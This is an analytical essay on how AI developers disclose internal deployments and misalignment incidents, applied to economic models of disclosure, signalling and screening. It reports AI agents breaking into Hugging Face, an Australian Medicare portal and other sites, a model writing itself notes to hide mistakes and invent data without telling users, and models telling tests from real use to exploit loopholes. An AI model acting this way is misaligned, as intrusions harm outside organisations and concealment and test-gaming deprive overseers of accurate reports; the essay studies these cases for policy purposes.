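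The framework sets its firmest deadlines for the incidents that matter least to outsiders. A model that writes odd notes to itself gets a six-day target, while a break-in at another organisation gets an initial notice "as soon as possible". Publishing a security hole before the victim has closed it would help other attackers. This justifies delaying the public report, but the victim should still be told at once. The six-day and 12-day targets apply only to publication.

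OpenAI also decides for itself which incidents qualify for disclosure. It says it will develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). The framework came after the company acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had published the story the day before, after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki.

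### Organisations whose systems the AI enters

A victim needs to know that an intruder got in, who sent it, and what it took. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, although in the most serious of the three cases the model had extracted credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't respond by changing its passwords or warning its customers.

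OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face knew about the attack and had begun to contain it before OpenAI got in touch. But Hugging Face didn't know who the attacker was. OpenAI's models were trying to get the answers to a test, which calls for a different response than a criminal gang's theft of data to sell. If Hugging Face had known this, it could have asked OpenAI to stop the test and hand over its logs. Instead it had to reconstruct the attack itself. The first commercial AI models it tried refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it used a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

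Delay also gives other attackers more time to exploit the same weakness. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took its portal offline on 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the break-in. A human hacker could have found the weakness at any time in those weeks. There is no sign that anyone did, and the exposed data was not very sensitive, so this delay probably did little harm. A five-week delay at a hospital or a power company might have been much more serious.

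### Governments

In the Medicare case, the Australian government needed to know what the agent had done and whether it had entered other systems. OpenAI's email described the weakness and offered a briefing, but it went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

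Nine of the days before the Prime Minister's office found out were due to delay within the government, and a legal deadline for the developer would not have shortened them. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, sensibly concluded that reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

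Governments have a harder problem when they make policy. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

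Private deployment makes this dilemma worse because much of the best evidence is in the developer's logs. A regulator may even need evidence of danger before it can demand those logs. Bengio and colleagues add that pre-deployment safety tests have become less reliable, since models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Records of what a model did during real work would help make up for this.

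The report also notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most such risk management is still voluntary. A government can learn from a framework what a company intends to do, but not whether the company did it, which ministers would want to know when deciding between voluntary commitments and binding rules.

### Researchers and forecasters

Forecasters need to know when a capability first appeared, and public releases may give them the wrong date. If every model came out six weeks after staff began using it, a forecaster could correct for the delay by moving the whole curve back six weeks. But if companies keep their strongest models internal for longer and longer, public progress will seem to slow while private progress continues at the old pace. The forecaster would then get the trend wrong as well as the date.

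Safety researchers need to know how often models misbehave, but OpenAI warned that its six reports describe individual cases and do not show this. Without rates, a researcher can't tell whether to spend a year on hidden mistakes or on unauthorised uploads. One report does give some figures, according to Mediafax. OpenAI's monitoring found models writing instructions to hide mistakes or other misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training the later GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold drop could mean that the newer model behaves better, or that it hides its mistakes in ways the monitoring misses. Outsiders would need to know how the monitoring works to judge.

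Some researchers have resorted to investigating incidents themselves. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, two months before the main attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity, but that the probing seemed to go further than the company's account. The newspaper's sources also say that OpenAI's staff learned of their AI's role in another incident, at the software repository RubyGems, only after the Nightingale Collective had found it. This work is useful, but it can uncover only incidents that leave public traces, so it would miss a model that quietly spoiled an experiment on its developer's own servers.

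### Customers and investors

Customers need to know how a product fails so they can decide how carefully to check its work. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered on 9 July that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had been writing itself instructions to conceal mistakes. In one example, an agent couldn't find some historical data, so it proposed inventing plausible values and not telling the user unless asked. Customers learned of this behaviour 69 days after OpenAI discovered it. The finished product may conceal mistakes more or less often than the model did in training, but anyone using it to collect figures that summer would have had good reason to check more of them.

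To value the company, investors need to know about its liabilities and about any unreleased model that may never be safe enough to sell. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in, a possible liability, for weeks before investors could. An Australian inquiry is examining whether the company could face criminal charges, although The Insider cites government sources who think it unlikely that OpenAI broke the law.

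Customers and investors who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one also have little reason to pay more for the careful one. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars, where a bad car is a "lemon". Suppose half the cars on sale are good and worth $8,000 to a buyer, and the other half are lemons worth $2,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $5,000. Owners who want at least $6,000 for a good car then withdraw it. Buyers realise that mostly lemons remain and offer less, until no good cars are left, even though many buyers would have paid $7,000 for one.

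A developer that spends heavily on safeguards is like someone selling a good used car to buyers who can't tell it from a bad one. If nobody outside the company can see the safeguards, the developer pays for them but gets the same price as a rival that skimped.

### An experiment with AI lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose among AI advisers when some may be lemons. The 330 online participants each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. A correct answer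 earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. At each level, one group of 50 people saw only the systems' names, and another group of 50 also saw an accuracy label. The label was only partly informative, because a third of the lemons also had high accuracy scores. A seventh group, of 30 people, had nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty.

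If λ is the share of lemons, the chance that a system with a high accuracy label is good is:

P(good | high label) = (1 − λ) / [(1 − λ) + λ/3]

That comes to 7 in 8 with three lemons, 2 in 3 with six, and 1 in 4 with nine. With six lemons, the label should make delegating to an AI worthwhile. Compared with answering unaided, delegating loses an expected 3 coins per decision without the label and gains an expected 3 coins with it.

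The label raised earnings by 36.4 coins per ten decisions with three lemons and by 23.8 with six, or roughly one extra correct answer in ten. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, which could easily be due to chance. People with the label did not delegate noticeably more often, but they chose better systems when they delegated. People without it learned surprisingly little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

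Complete information helped much more, adding 91.4 coins per ten decisions in the market with nine lemons. People in that group could always pick a system that was right nine times in ten, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

These results are evidence about only half of Akerlof's argument. The researchers fixed the price and simulated the systems, so good sellers could not leave the market. The experiment therefore shows how buyers cope with low-quality systems, but not whether hidden quality drives careful developers out.

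The results apply only partly to regulators who judge systems they can't see. Participants knew that ten systems existed, could refuse to use any of them, and found out after every decision whether they were right. A regulator may not know that an internal model exists, often can't refuse it on the public's behalf, and may get no feedback until something goes badly wrong. A mistake cost participants ten cents, so it made sense for them to judge the systems by average performance, but a regulator has to worry about rare disasters that hardly affect an average. Regulators do have some advantages over participants, including expert staff and, in some places, the power to demand documents.

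The finding most likely to carry over to AI disclosure is that incomplete information can be useful. With just one imperfect score, participants avoided many of the lemons. But the researchers wrote the labels themselves and made sure that a low score always meant a lemon. A developer that writes its own safety report has an interest in the result, so a regulator should expect to learn less from it than participants learned from the label.

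### The public

To decide which rules to support and whom to trust, the public needs to know what risks it faces and how well the companies manage them. Telling a government does not ensure that the public finds out. Australians heard about the Medicare break-in two weeks after OpenAI's email and nine days after the portal went offline. During those two weeks, the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. The emails showing this became public in November because a senator asked for them.

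Secrecy can also make a minor incident look worse. The agent took no patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But KBIA reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman about how long OpenAI had taken to deliver the news and how it had done so. People who learn of a small incident three months late may reasonably wonder what else they haven't been told.

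On 23 September, Altman was among the AI executives who urged the United Nations to regulate their technology. Most people who listened to his speech had to judge it without knowing that one of his company's agents had broken into a government website in June, because Albanese didn't announce the break-in until 24 September.

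## Why would a developer stay silent, and what does silence reveal?

A developer may stay silent because its safety evidence is bad, or because it wants to protect trade secrets or security. Sometimes outsiders don't know that it has any evidence, so nobody asks. Silence is therefore usually only a weak sign that the evidence is bad. It is a stronger sign when outsiders know which evidence the company is withholding and that publishing it would do little harm.

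In 1981 two economists reached a much harsher conclusion. Under their assumptions, a company that says nothing gives everything away.

### The unraveling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he labels a box "at least six apples," buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty.

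The argument also applies to AI developers. Suppose each company has a safety score that summarizes what it could prove about its safety, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Outsiders reward each company with business, investment or lighter regulation in proportion to the score they expect it to have. If no company discloses its score, they expect each one to score 0.5.

The company with the best score has the most to gain from disclosing, so it discloses first. That slightly lowers the average among the silent companies, so the next best discloses too. Once every company above 0.5 has disclosed, the rest average 0.25, and those between 0.25 and 0.5 do better by disclosing. The average then falls to 0.125, and this process, called unraveling, continues until only the worst company has no reason to disclose.

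If every company scoring below some threshold t stays silent, outsiders expect a silent company to score t/2. A company scoring exactly t must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t = t/2, which is true only at t = 0.

Grossman found it remarkable that buyers' suspicion is enough to make even a monopolist disclose. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves essentially the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data, and suggests that such models also fit a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator.

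Something like unraveling may have happened in late 2026, when OpenAI published its pretraining scores in November and Anthropic followed with its own chart in December. But Anthropic may have had other reasons for publishing, and one company following another falls far short of disclosure across the industry.

### Do the premises hold for private deployments?

Outsiders must know that the company has the evidence, be able to verify it, and draw the right conclusion when the company withholds it. Disclosure must also be free. Private AI deployments make all of these conditions harder to meet.

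The most obvious problem with drawing conclusions from a developer's silence is that the public may not know there is anything to disclose. Readers of OpenAI's six incident reports on 16 September had no reason to ask why the Medicare break-in was missing, because the public didn't hear of it until eight days later. Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. Anthropic said nothing for three months about its models' first break-in because it hadn't noticed it.

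Only some claims can be verified. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Safety reports contain both kinds of claim. No measurement can settle whether safeguards are "adequate". Logs could settle whether a classifier ran on a given day, but outsiders don't have them. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unusual because anyone could download and check it.

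Milgrom's version adds a stricter requirement, that the audience can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Anthropic partly meets this requirement by marking where it has redacted a risk report. Readers then know that something is missing, but they cannot know about evidence that never went into the report.

Even an honest and complete report may be too long for anyone to absorb. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of the seller's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer that runs 20 comparable safety tests but has room for only five in its summary might report the five best results. A sensible reader would assume that the other 15 are no better than the worst of these, but few people read a summary that way.

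The argument also assumes that the company cares what its audience thinks. Grossman's seller cares because he wants a higher price, but a model used only inside the company has no buyers. Its developer still has to worry about regulators, investors and its own staff, though they probably put less pressure on it than a customer who is about to leave.

### When disclosure is costly

Charnock and colleagues describe several risks of disclosing internal deployments. Naming an internal model's family could alert rivals to a new training run well before release. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. If a company reported a large shift of computing towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

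They also count damage to the company's reputation, when a report reveals weak safeguards, among the harms of disclosure. In the unraveling argument, disclosure doesn't cause this damage, because an audience that interprets silence correctly has already lowered its opinion of the company. But publishing does compromise trade secrets and security, even for a company with excellent safeguards.

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of this kind to the theory in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the model for students at Stanford. Let disclosure cost every company c, measured on the same scale as the safety score. If companies below t stay silent, silence is worth t/2, while disclosure is worth t − c to the company at the threshold. Setting these equal gives:

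t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With c = 0.1, the worst 20% of companies stay silent, and outsiders correctly expect them to score 0.1 on average. A company scoring 0.19 is nearly twice as safe as outsiders assume, but it stays silent because proving its score would leave it with only 0.09 after subtracting c. If c reaches 0.5, no company discloses.

According to a later result of Verrecchia's, summarised in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001), the threshold is also lower when information is more precise, because withholding it does the company more harm. Safety tests that a model can recognise as tests don't give very precise information, which is another reason to expect silence.

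A falling competitive cost could explain why some disclosures are late. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the original paper, Zhu suggests that this cost may shrink over time and lower the threshold for disclosure. A training method is worth less as a secret once rivals have discovered it themselves. A developer with middling evidence might therefore publish six months late without changing its mind about secrecy. Outsiders would find this delay hard to distinguish from a slow investigation.

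Smith points out that companies in this model would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. With c = 0.1, the average company ends up with 0.42, compared with 0.5 if none disclosed. Disclosure only moves trust from some companies to others, and the four-fifths that disclose each give up 0.1 to do so. Even developers with good records may therefore share an interest in weak disclosure norms. The model leaves out what the public gains from knowing which companies are dangerous.

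The weakest assumption is that disclosure costs every company the same. In AI, the most advanced developer probably has the most valuable secrets. Smith mentions a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke a rival or another party to harm the company, and sometimes only companies with moderate news disclose. If frontier AI works this way, the silent group includes some of the best systems as well as the worst, and silence is much harder to interpret.

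### When nobody knows whether there is anything to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examines why managers withhold information even when they have no trade secrets to protect. In the version of the explanation that Smith teaches, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

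To apply this to private deployments, suppose that a company has a private system, and evidence about its safety, with probability p. Otherwise it has nothing to show, and outsiders who knew this would value it at the average, 1/2. Disclosure is free. If companies with scores below t stay silent, the silent group contains a share 1 − p of all companies that have nothing to show, and a share pt that are hiding evidence worth t/2 on average. The value of silence is the average over the whole group:

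V = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A company at the threshold is indifferent, so V = t. Multiplying out gives:

pt² = (1 − p)(1 − 2t)

Adding (1 − p)t² to both sides turns this into t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)². Taking square roots and solving for t gives:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The table shows what share of companies with a private system stay silent. The last column adds a disclosure cost of 0.1, using the same method with V = t − 0.1.

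| Chance that a company has a private system (p) | Silent if disclosure is free | Silent if disclosure costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 35% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% |

When disclosure is free, the threshold is also the score that outsiders should expect from a silent company. At p = 0.5, silence lowers their estimate only from 0.5 to 0.41, because 71% of silent companies have nothing to show. At p = 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.24, and 68% of silent companies are hiding something. How much outsiders should infer from silence therefore depends on what they already know.

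By November 2026, p was close to 1 for whether Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models, but much lower for whether either company had, for example, an unreported break-in that month. For developers that disclose and leak less, p may be low for both questions. Silence is therefore least informative when it comes from a company nobody suspects, even though that company may have the most to report.

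### Would it help to make hidden systems known?

If p were 1, a developer could no longer hide in this way. A register of internal models would bring p closer to 1 even if it contained no test results, because outsiders could then ask about a particular system and draw conclusions from a refusal. It would work better if each entry also listed the tests the company had run, since the theory requires outsiders to know that both the system and the evidence exist.

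In a later model, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye gives investors some chance of finding out whether a firm has received information. The higher that chance, the lower the threshold for disclosure, so firms reveal more. Using a related model, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) find in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* that public information can increase voluntary disclosure rather than replace it. Both results come from models of financial markets, where investors can mark a company down immediately. A regulator that cannot penalise silence would gain less from a register.

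A register also doesn't reduce the cost of disclosure. In the bottom row of the table, a fifth of companies stay silent even though everyone knows that every company has a system.

The silence threshold also depends on the value of 1/2 assigned to a company with nothing to show. That value suits an investor who has heard no news about a firm, but a regulator might reasonably use 1, the safest possible score, because a company with no private system poses no danger from one. The threshold then rises from 0.41 to 0.73 at p = 0.5, and from 0.24 to 0.37 at p = 0.9. Pretending to have no hidden system is therefore more tempting than pretending to have no news, which makes it more useful to establish that the system exists.

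More seriously, the model treats p as fixed, whereas a developer can lower it by testing less. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. If outsiders punish bad results more than missing ones, the easiest response is to run fewer tests. Developers that disclose a system would then also need some duty to test it, or outsiders would need to choose the tests.

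According to Smith, researchers have also found that managers forecast poor results more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for frankness or may fear lawsuits. The model leaves out both motives because it assumes that managers care only about the current share price. OpenAI's six incident reports and Anthropic's admission about its classifiers are similar disclosures of bad news. A developer also has good reason to disclose a problem first if it expects journalists or former staff to reveal it.

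### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

Many people do not treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver had to act. They also asked both players about their beliefs.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were right on average. Many receivers trusted silent senders too much, at least without repeated feedback, so it made sense for senders to stay silent when their information was unfavourable.

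A small example shows how the receiver's mistake benefits the sender. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to guess high. If senders hide only 1s and 2s, the average hidden number is 1.5. A receiver who treats silence as no news guesses 3, which is twice as high, so a sender with a 2 benefits from staying silent.

The safety scores can show how much credulity it takes to stop unraveling. Let disclosure be free and every company have evidence, but let a share n of the audience always value a silent company at 1/2. The rest reason correctly and value it at t/2. The threshold condition is t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2, which gives:

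t = n / (1 + n)

If a quarter of the audience is credulous, the worst 20% of companies stay silent, the same share as with a disclosure cost of 0.1. If half the audience is credulous, the worst third stay silent. These figures come from the model, not the experiment, but they suggest that a fairly small trusting minority can keep as many companies silent as a real trade secret can.

Feedback is the most likely remedy, but the public gets very little of it about private deployments, so someone who wrongly trusts a silent developer may never find out. Even feedback may not be enough, since it did little for the participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment. Regulators have the expertise to do better. For everyone else, a VoxEU column about the experiment recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence". One way to do this would be to publish a list of developers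 that declined to answer a standard set of questions.

### Are delays and risk reports credible signals?

Outsiders who can't verify what a company says can still watch what it is willing to pay for. Dye (1986) notes in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that many studies assume a company's announcements are not credible without costly signals. Michael Spence introduced the idea of costly signals in 1973, using education as his example. Talented workers find studying easier, so they study for longer, and employers can identify them by their schooling even if it teaches them nothing useful.

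An expensive action signals that a developer is careful only if it costs a careful developer less than a careless one. Suppose that a reputation for safety is worth $10 million to a developer, and that letting outsiders attack its safeguards leads to repairs costing $2 million for a careful developer and $15 million for a careless one. Only the careful developer would allow the attacks. If the repairs cost each of them $2 million, both would allow them, and outsiders could not tell which was careful.

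Delaying a release does not credibly signal that a model is safe. The developer of a safe model loses sales by waiting, while the developer of an uncontrollable one may have little it could sell, so delay costs the developer of the worse model less. Outsiders could therefore infer from OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra that the model had a problem.

The delay could still be weak evidence that OpenAI is careful, if a careless developer would have released the same model. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety delay from a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product, and a developer that keeps using the model internally gives up only part of its value. OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluation is stronger evidence, because it held up the company's own research as well as its sales.

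Publishing a risk report is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless one could hire the same writers. Charnock and colleagues expect each additional report to cost relatively little once a company already produces system cards and evaluation results. A report is more informative if it contains claims that someone could later prove wrong, or disclosures that would have hurt a careless company. Anthropic made a disclosure of the second kind when it admitted that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months. The admission is fairly convincing evidence of candour, since it invited questions that a company with worse secrets would prefer to avoid, but it is hardly evidence of good safeguards.

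Grossman offers another solution for qualities that nobody can verify at the time of sale. A buyer can't inspect how well a car was built but will notice if it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty. Bad cars break down more often, so the warranty costs their makers more, and buyers become suspicious of anyone who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any damage its internal agents do to outsiders. This would suit incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim noticed and the culprit eventually came forward. It would not work for damage that nobody traces to the developer, or for a catastrophe that costs more than the company's assets could cover.

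### Do developers have reasons to mislead?

Charnock and colleagues think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports on internal deployment. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce the risks of internal use. Regulators and others can use this framework against a company if its claims turn out to be false or incomplete.

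This argument is reasonable for outright lies about facts that are likely to become public. It is much weaker in other cases, because a record deters lying only if somebody can compare it with the truth. Charnock and colleagues concede in the same section that outsiders without access to internal systems can hardly check a report, and that a developer could understate its risks. If a false statement has a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain for lying to be a loss on average.

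The paper also describes reasons a developer might mislead. Admitting that a model works with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention, and poor results from safeguard tests could embarrass the company. These incentives probably matter to a developer that is raising money or preparing a launch.

Developers seldom need to lie to mislead outsiders. Grossman and Milgrom both assume that companies make no false statements, but when their other assumptions fail, companies can still give a much too favourable impression by choosing which true things to say. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of its mathematical results may be an example. A written record of a company's statements is a poor defence against this because it doesn't show what the company left out.

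The claim about weak incentives becomes more plausible as outsiders get better access. Charnock and colleagues point to a risk assessment that METR published after they submitted their paper. It covered internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let METR use their strongest internal models. A developer that expects METR to look at a model has much more reason to describe it accurately.

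## How well can outside safety tests separate safe deployments from unsafe ones?

Outside tests can find dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, sometimes before a model's release, but nobody knows how often they miss an unsafe deployment. Whether a deployment passes can also depend on seemingly technical choices, such as whether the tester counts cheating as failure. For private deployments, the biggest problem is probably that tests can't catch systems that developers never submit.

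Outsiders can screen deployments with a test, accepting some errors as a doctor does with a blood test, or with a choice of terms.

### Screening with an imperfect test

Suppose 10 of 100 deployments are unsafe. A test catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones, and any deployment that fails has to stop. If developers submit everything, the test catches eight unsafe deployments and misses two. It also fails nine safe ones, so just over half of the 17 deployments that have to stop are safe.

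Now suppose developers submit all 90 safe deployments but only three of the unsafe ones. The other seven stay in use untested.

| | Developers submit everything | Developers submit only 3 of the 10 unsafe deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deployments caught | 8 | 2.4 |
| Unsafe deployments that pass | 2 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe deployments never tested | 0 | 7 |
| Unsafe deployments still in use | 2 | 7.6 |
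| Unsafe share of those that pass | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The decimals are averages. The number of unsafe deployments in use nearly quadrupled, but a regulator that looked only at the deployments that passed would think the scheme had become much safer.

If U deployments are unsafe, developers submit a share q of them, and the test catches a share s of those submitted, then:

unsafe deployments still in use = U(1 − qs)

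If developers submit 30% of unsafe deployments (q = 30%), a perfect test still leaves seven in use. A poor test that catches 30% (s = 30%) also leaves seven if developers submit everything. Starting from the values in the right-hand column, raising q by ten percentage points removes 0.8 unsafe deployments, while raising s by ten points removes 0.3. When q is lower than s, making the inventory more complete therefore removes more unsafe deployments than improving the test by the same number of points.

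A deployment can also escape testing without anyone hiding it, because staff may drift into relying on a model that nobody decided to deploy.

If a test catches an unsafe system 80% of the time and its errors are independent between attempts, a developer who can resubmit an unsafe system unchanged has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³). The tester should therefore count the attempts and ask the developer what changed between them.

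The 80% and 10% figures are invented. Nobody has comparable numbers for real tests of frontier models, because measuring them would require a large set of deployments already known to be safe or unsafe. Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many a tester finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

Rare faults are especially hard to catch. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks. After 1,000 tests without a fault, the chance that the assistant is misaligned is below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on only 0.1% of tasks, the same test results would leave a 27% chance that it was misaligned,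 and such an assistant would still produce about ten insecure programs in 10,000 uses. Both calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may not be true.

### Screening with a choice of terms

In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed how insurers can separate customers whose risks they can't observe. Suppose a car insurer offers a $100 discount to drivers who agree to pay the first $1,000 of any claim. Ignoring how much each driver dislikes risk, a careful driver with a 2% chance of an accident expects to pay $20 and takes the discount, while a careless one with a 20% chance expects to pay $200 and keeps full cover. The insurer learns who is careful from which option each driver chooses.

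A regulator could offer AI developers a similar choice. A developer that accepts an audit may use its system widely, which is worth 10 to it. The audit costs a safe developer 2 and an unsafe one 9, because the unsafe one has expensive faults to repair. A developer that refuses the audit must keep its use below a cap, and this limited use is worth 4.

| | Audited wide use | Unaudited use, cap enforced | Unaudited use, cap not enforced |
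|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Unsafe developer | 10 − 9 = 1 | 4 | 10 |

If the regulator can enforce the cap, the safe developer chooses the audit and the unsafe one chooses limited use. If it can't, unaudited use is worth the full 10 and both developers avoid the audit, so the regulator learns nothing from their choices.

More generally, safe and unsafe developers make different choices when unaudited use is worth between 1 and 8. Below 1, both accept the audit, and the regulator has to rely on the auditor's findings to tell them apart. The audit must also cost an unsafe developer much more than a safe one. If an unsafe developer could get through it at a cost below 6, it would choose the audit too.

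Partial enforcement can deter safe developers from breaking the cap without deterring unsafe ones. Suppose a developer that breaks the cap gets 10 if nobody notices and nothing if the regulator catches it. A safe developer prefers the audit once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%, but an unsafe one respects the cap only once that chance exceeds 60%. Between those figures, safe developers pay for audits while unsafe ones continue wide use. At a 30% chance of detection, a fine of more than 10, on top of losing the use of the system, would make the unsafe developer respect the cap.

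A regulator could cap the number of customers for a public product and check compliance fairly easily. For internal deployment, the cap would have to apply to something like computing power, the number of AI agents or their permissions, none of which outsiders can currently observe. Checking such a cap would require an auditor with access to the whole company, not just to the model.

Offering developers a choice of terms also works only if they know whether their systems are safe. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe will expect the audit to be a small burden and choose it. The audit may still find the fault, but the screening then depends on how good the audit is.

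### Can a rule keep out every unsafe developer and no safe one?

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) combine testing with a choice of terms in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They ask when a regulator can achieve what they call the "perfect market outcome", deterring every developer that breaks a rule while keeping every developer that follows it.

In their model, the regulator can't look inside an AI system and sees only evidence of how it behaves, such as its errors on test questions. A developer pays a fee C to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn, up to a maximum R, depending on the evidence. Let P be the probability distribution of the evidence that a developer's system produces, and π(Z) the value of a licence when the evidence is Z. The menu has to meet two conditions:

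- if P breaks the rule, E[π(Z)] ≤ C for every licence, so the developer can't expect to earn back its fee and stays out;
- if P follows the rule, E[π(Z)] > C for at least one licence, so the developer enters.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of rule-breaking distributions is a credal set, meaning that it is closed and convex. "Convex" means any random mixture of two rule-breaking systems must also break the rule. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a system exactly on the threshold must fail.

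Checklists usually violate the condition. Suppose that to pass, a system must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests in each of two fields, biology and cybersecurity. Model A refuses 100% in biology and 82% in cybersecurity, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. If a developer sends each request to A or B with equal probability, the combined system refuses 91% in each field and passes, even though neither model has improved.

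No licence design can stop rule-breakers from profiting without also shutting out a developer that follows the rule. For the mixture, the expected value of any licence is the average of its values for A and B, so if neither A nor B can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. The same is true of an honest developer whose single model refuses 91% in both fields, because its evidence looks the same as the mixture's.

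The theorem concerns a licence whose payout depends on a single draw of evidence. With thousands of independent answers, a regulator could estimate both refusal rates, fail A and B, and pass the honest developer, but it would still pass the developer that switches between A and B.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways round the problem. The regulator can treat every mixture of rule-breaking systems as breaking the rule, which excludes some developers that comply, or it can replace the checklist with something like a weighted average. A simple average would not separate the systems in the example, because A, B and the honest developer's model all average 91%. For severe dangers, excluding a few safe systems seems the better choice, since good behaviour in biology does not make up for a cyberattack.

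When the rule concerns a single average, a licence can work like a bet that the developer places on its own system. Suppose the rule requires more than 90% of answers to be safe. The developer stakes its fee, and the regulator multiplies the stake by 1.1 for each safe answer and by 0.1 for each unsafe one. A system that is safe exactly 90% of the time breaks even on average, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. One that is safe 99% of the time gains an average of 9% per answer until the stake reaches the maximum. One that is safe 80% of the time loses an average of 10% per answer, so only a developer that expects to comply would want to place the bet.

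The researchers tried a related method on models that classify photographs of birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. With a fee of 15, the licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the maximum of 250. The model trained in the ordinary way never earned back its fee.

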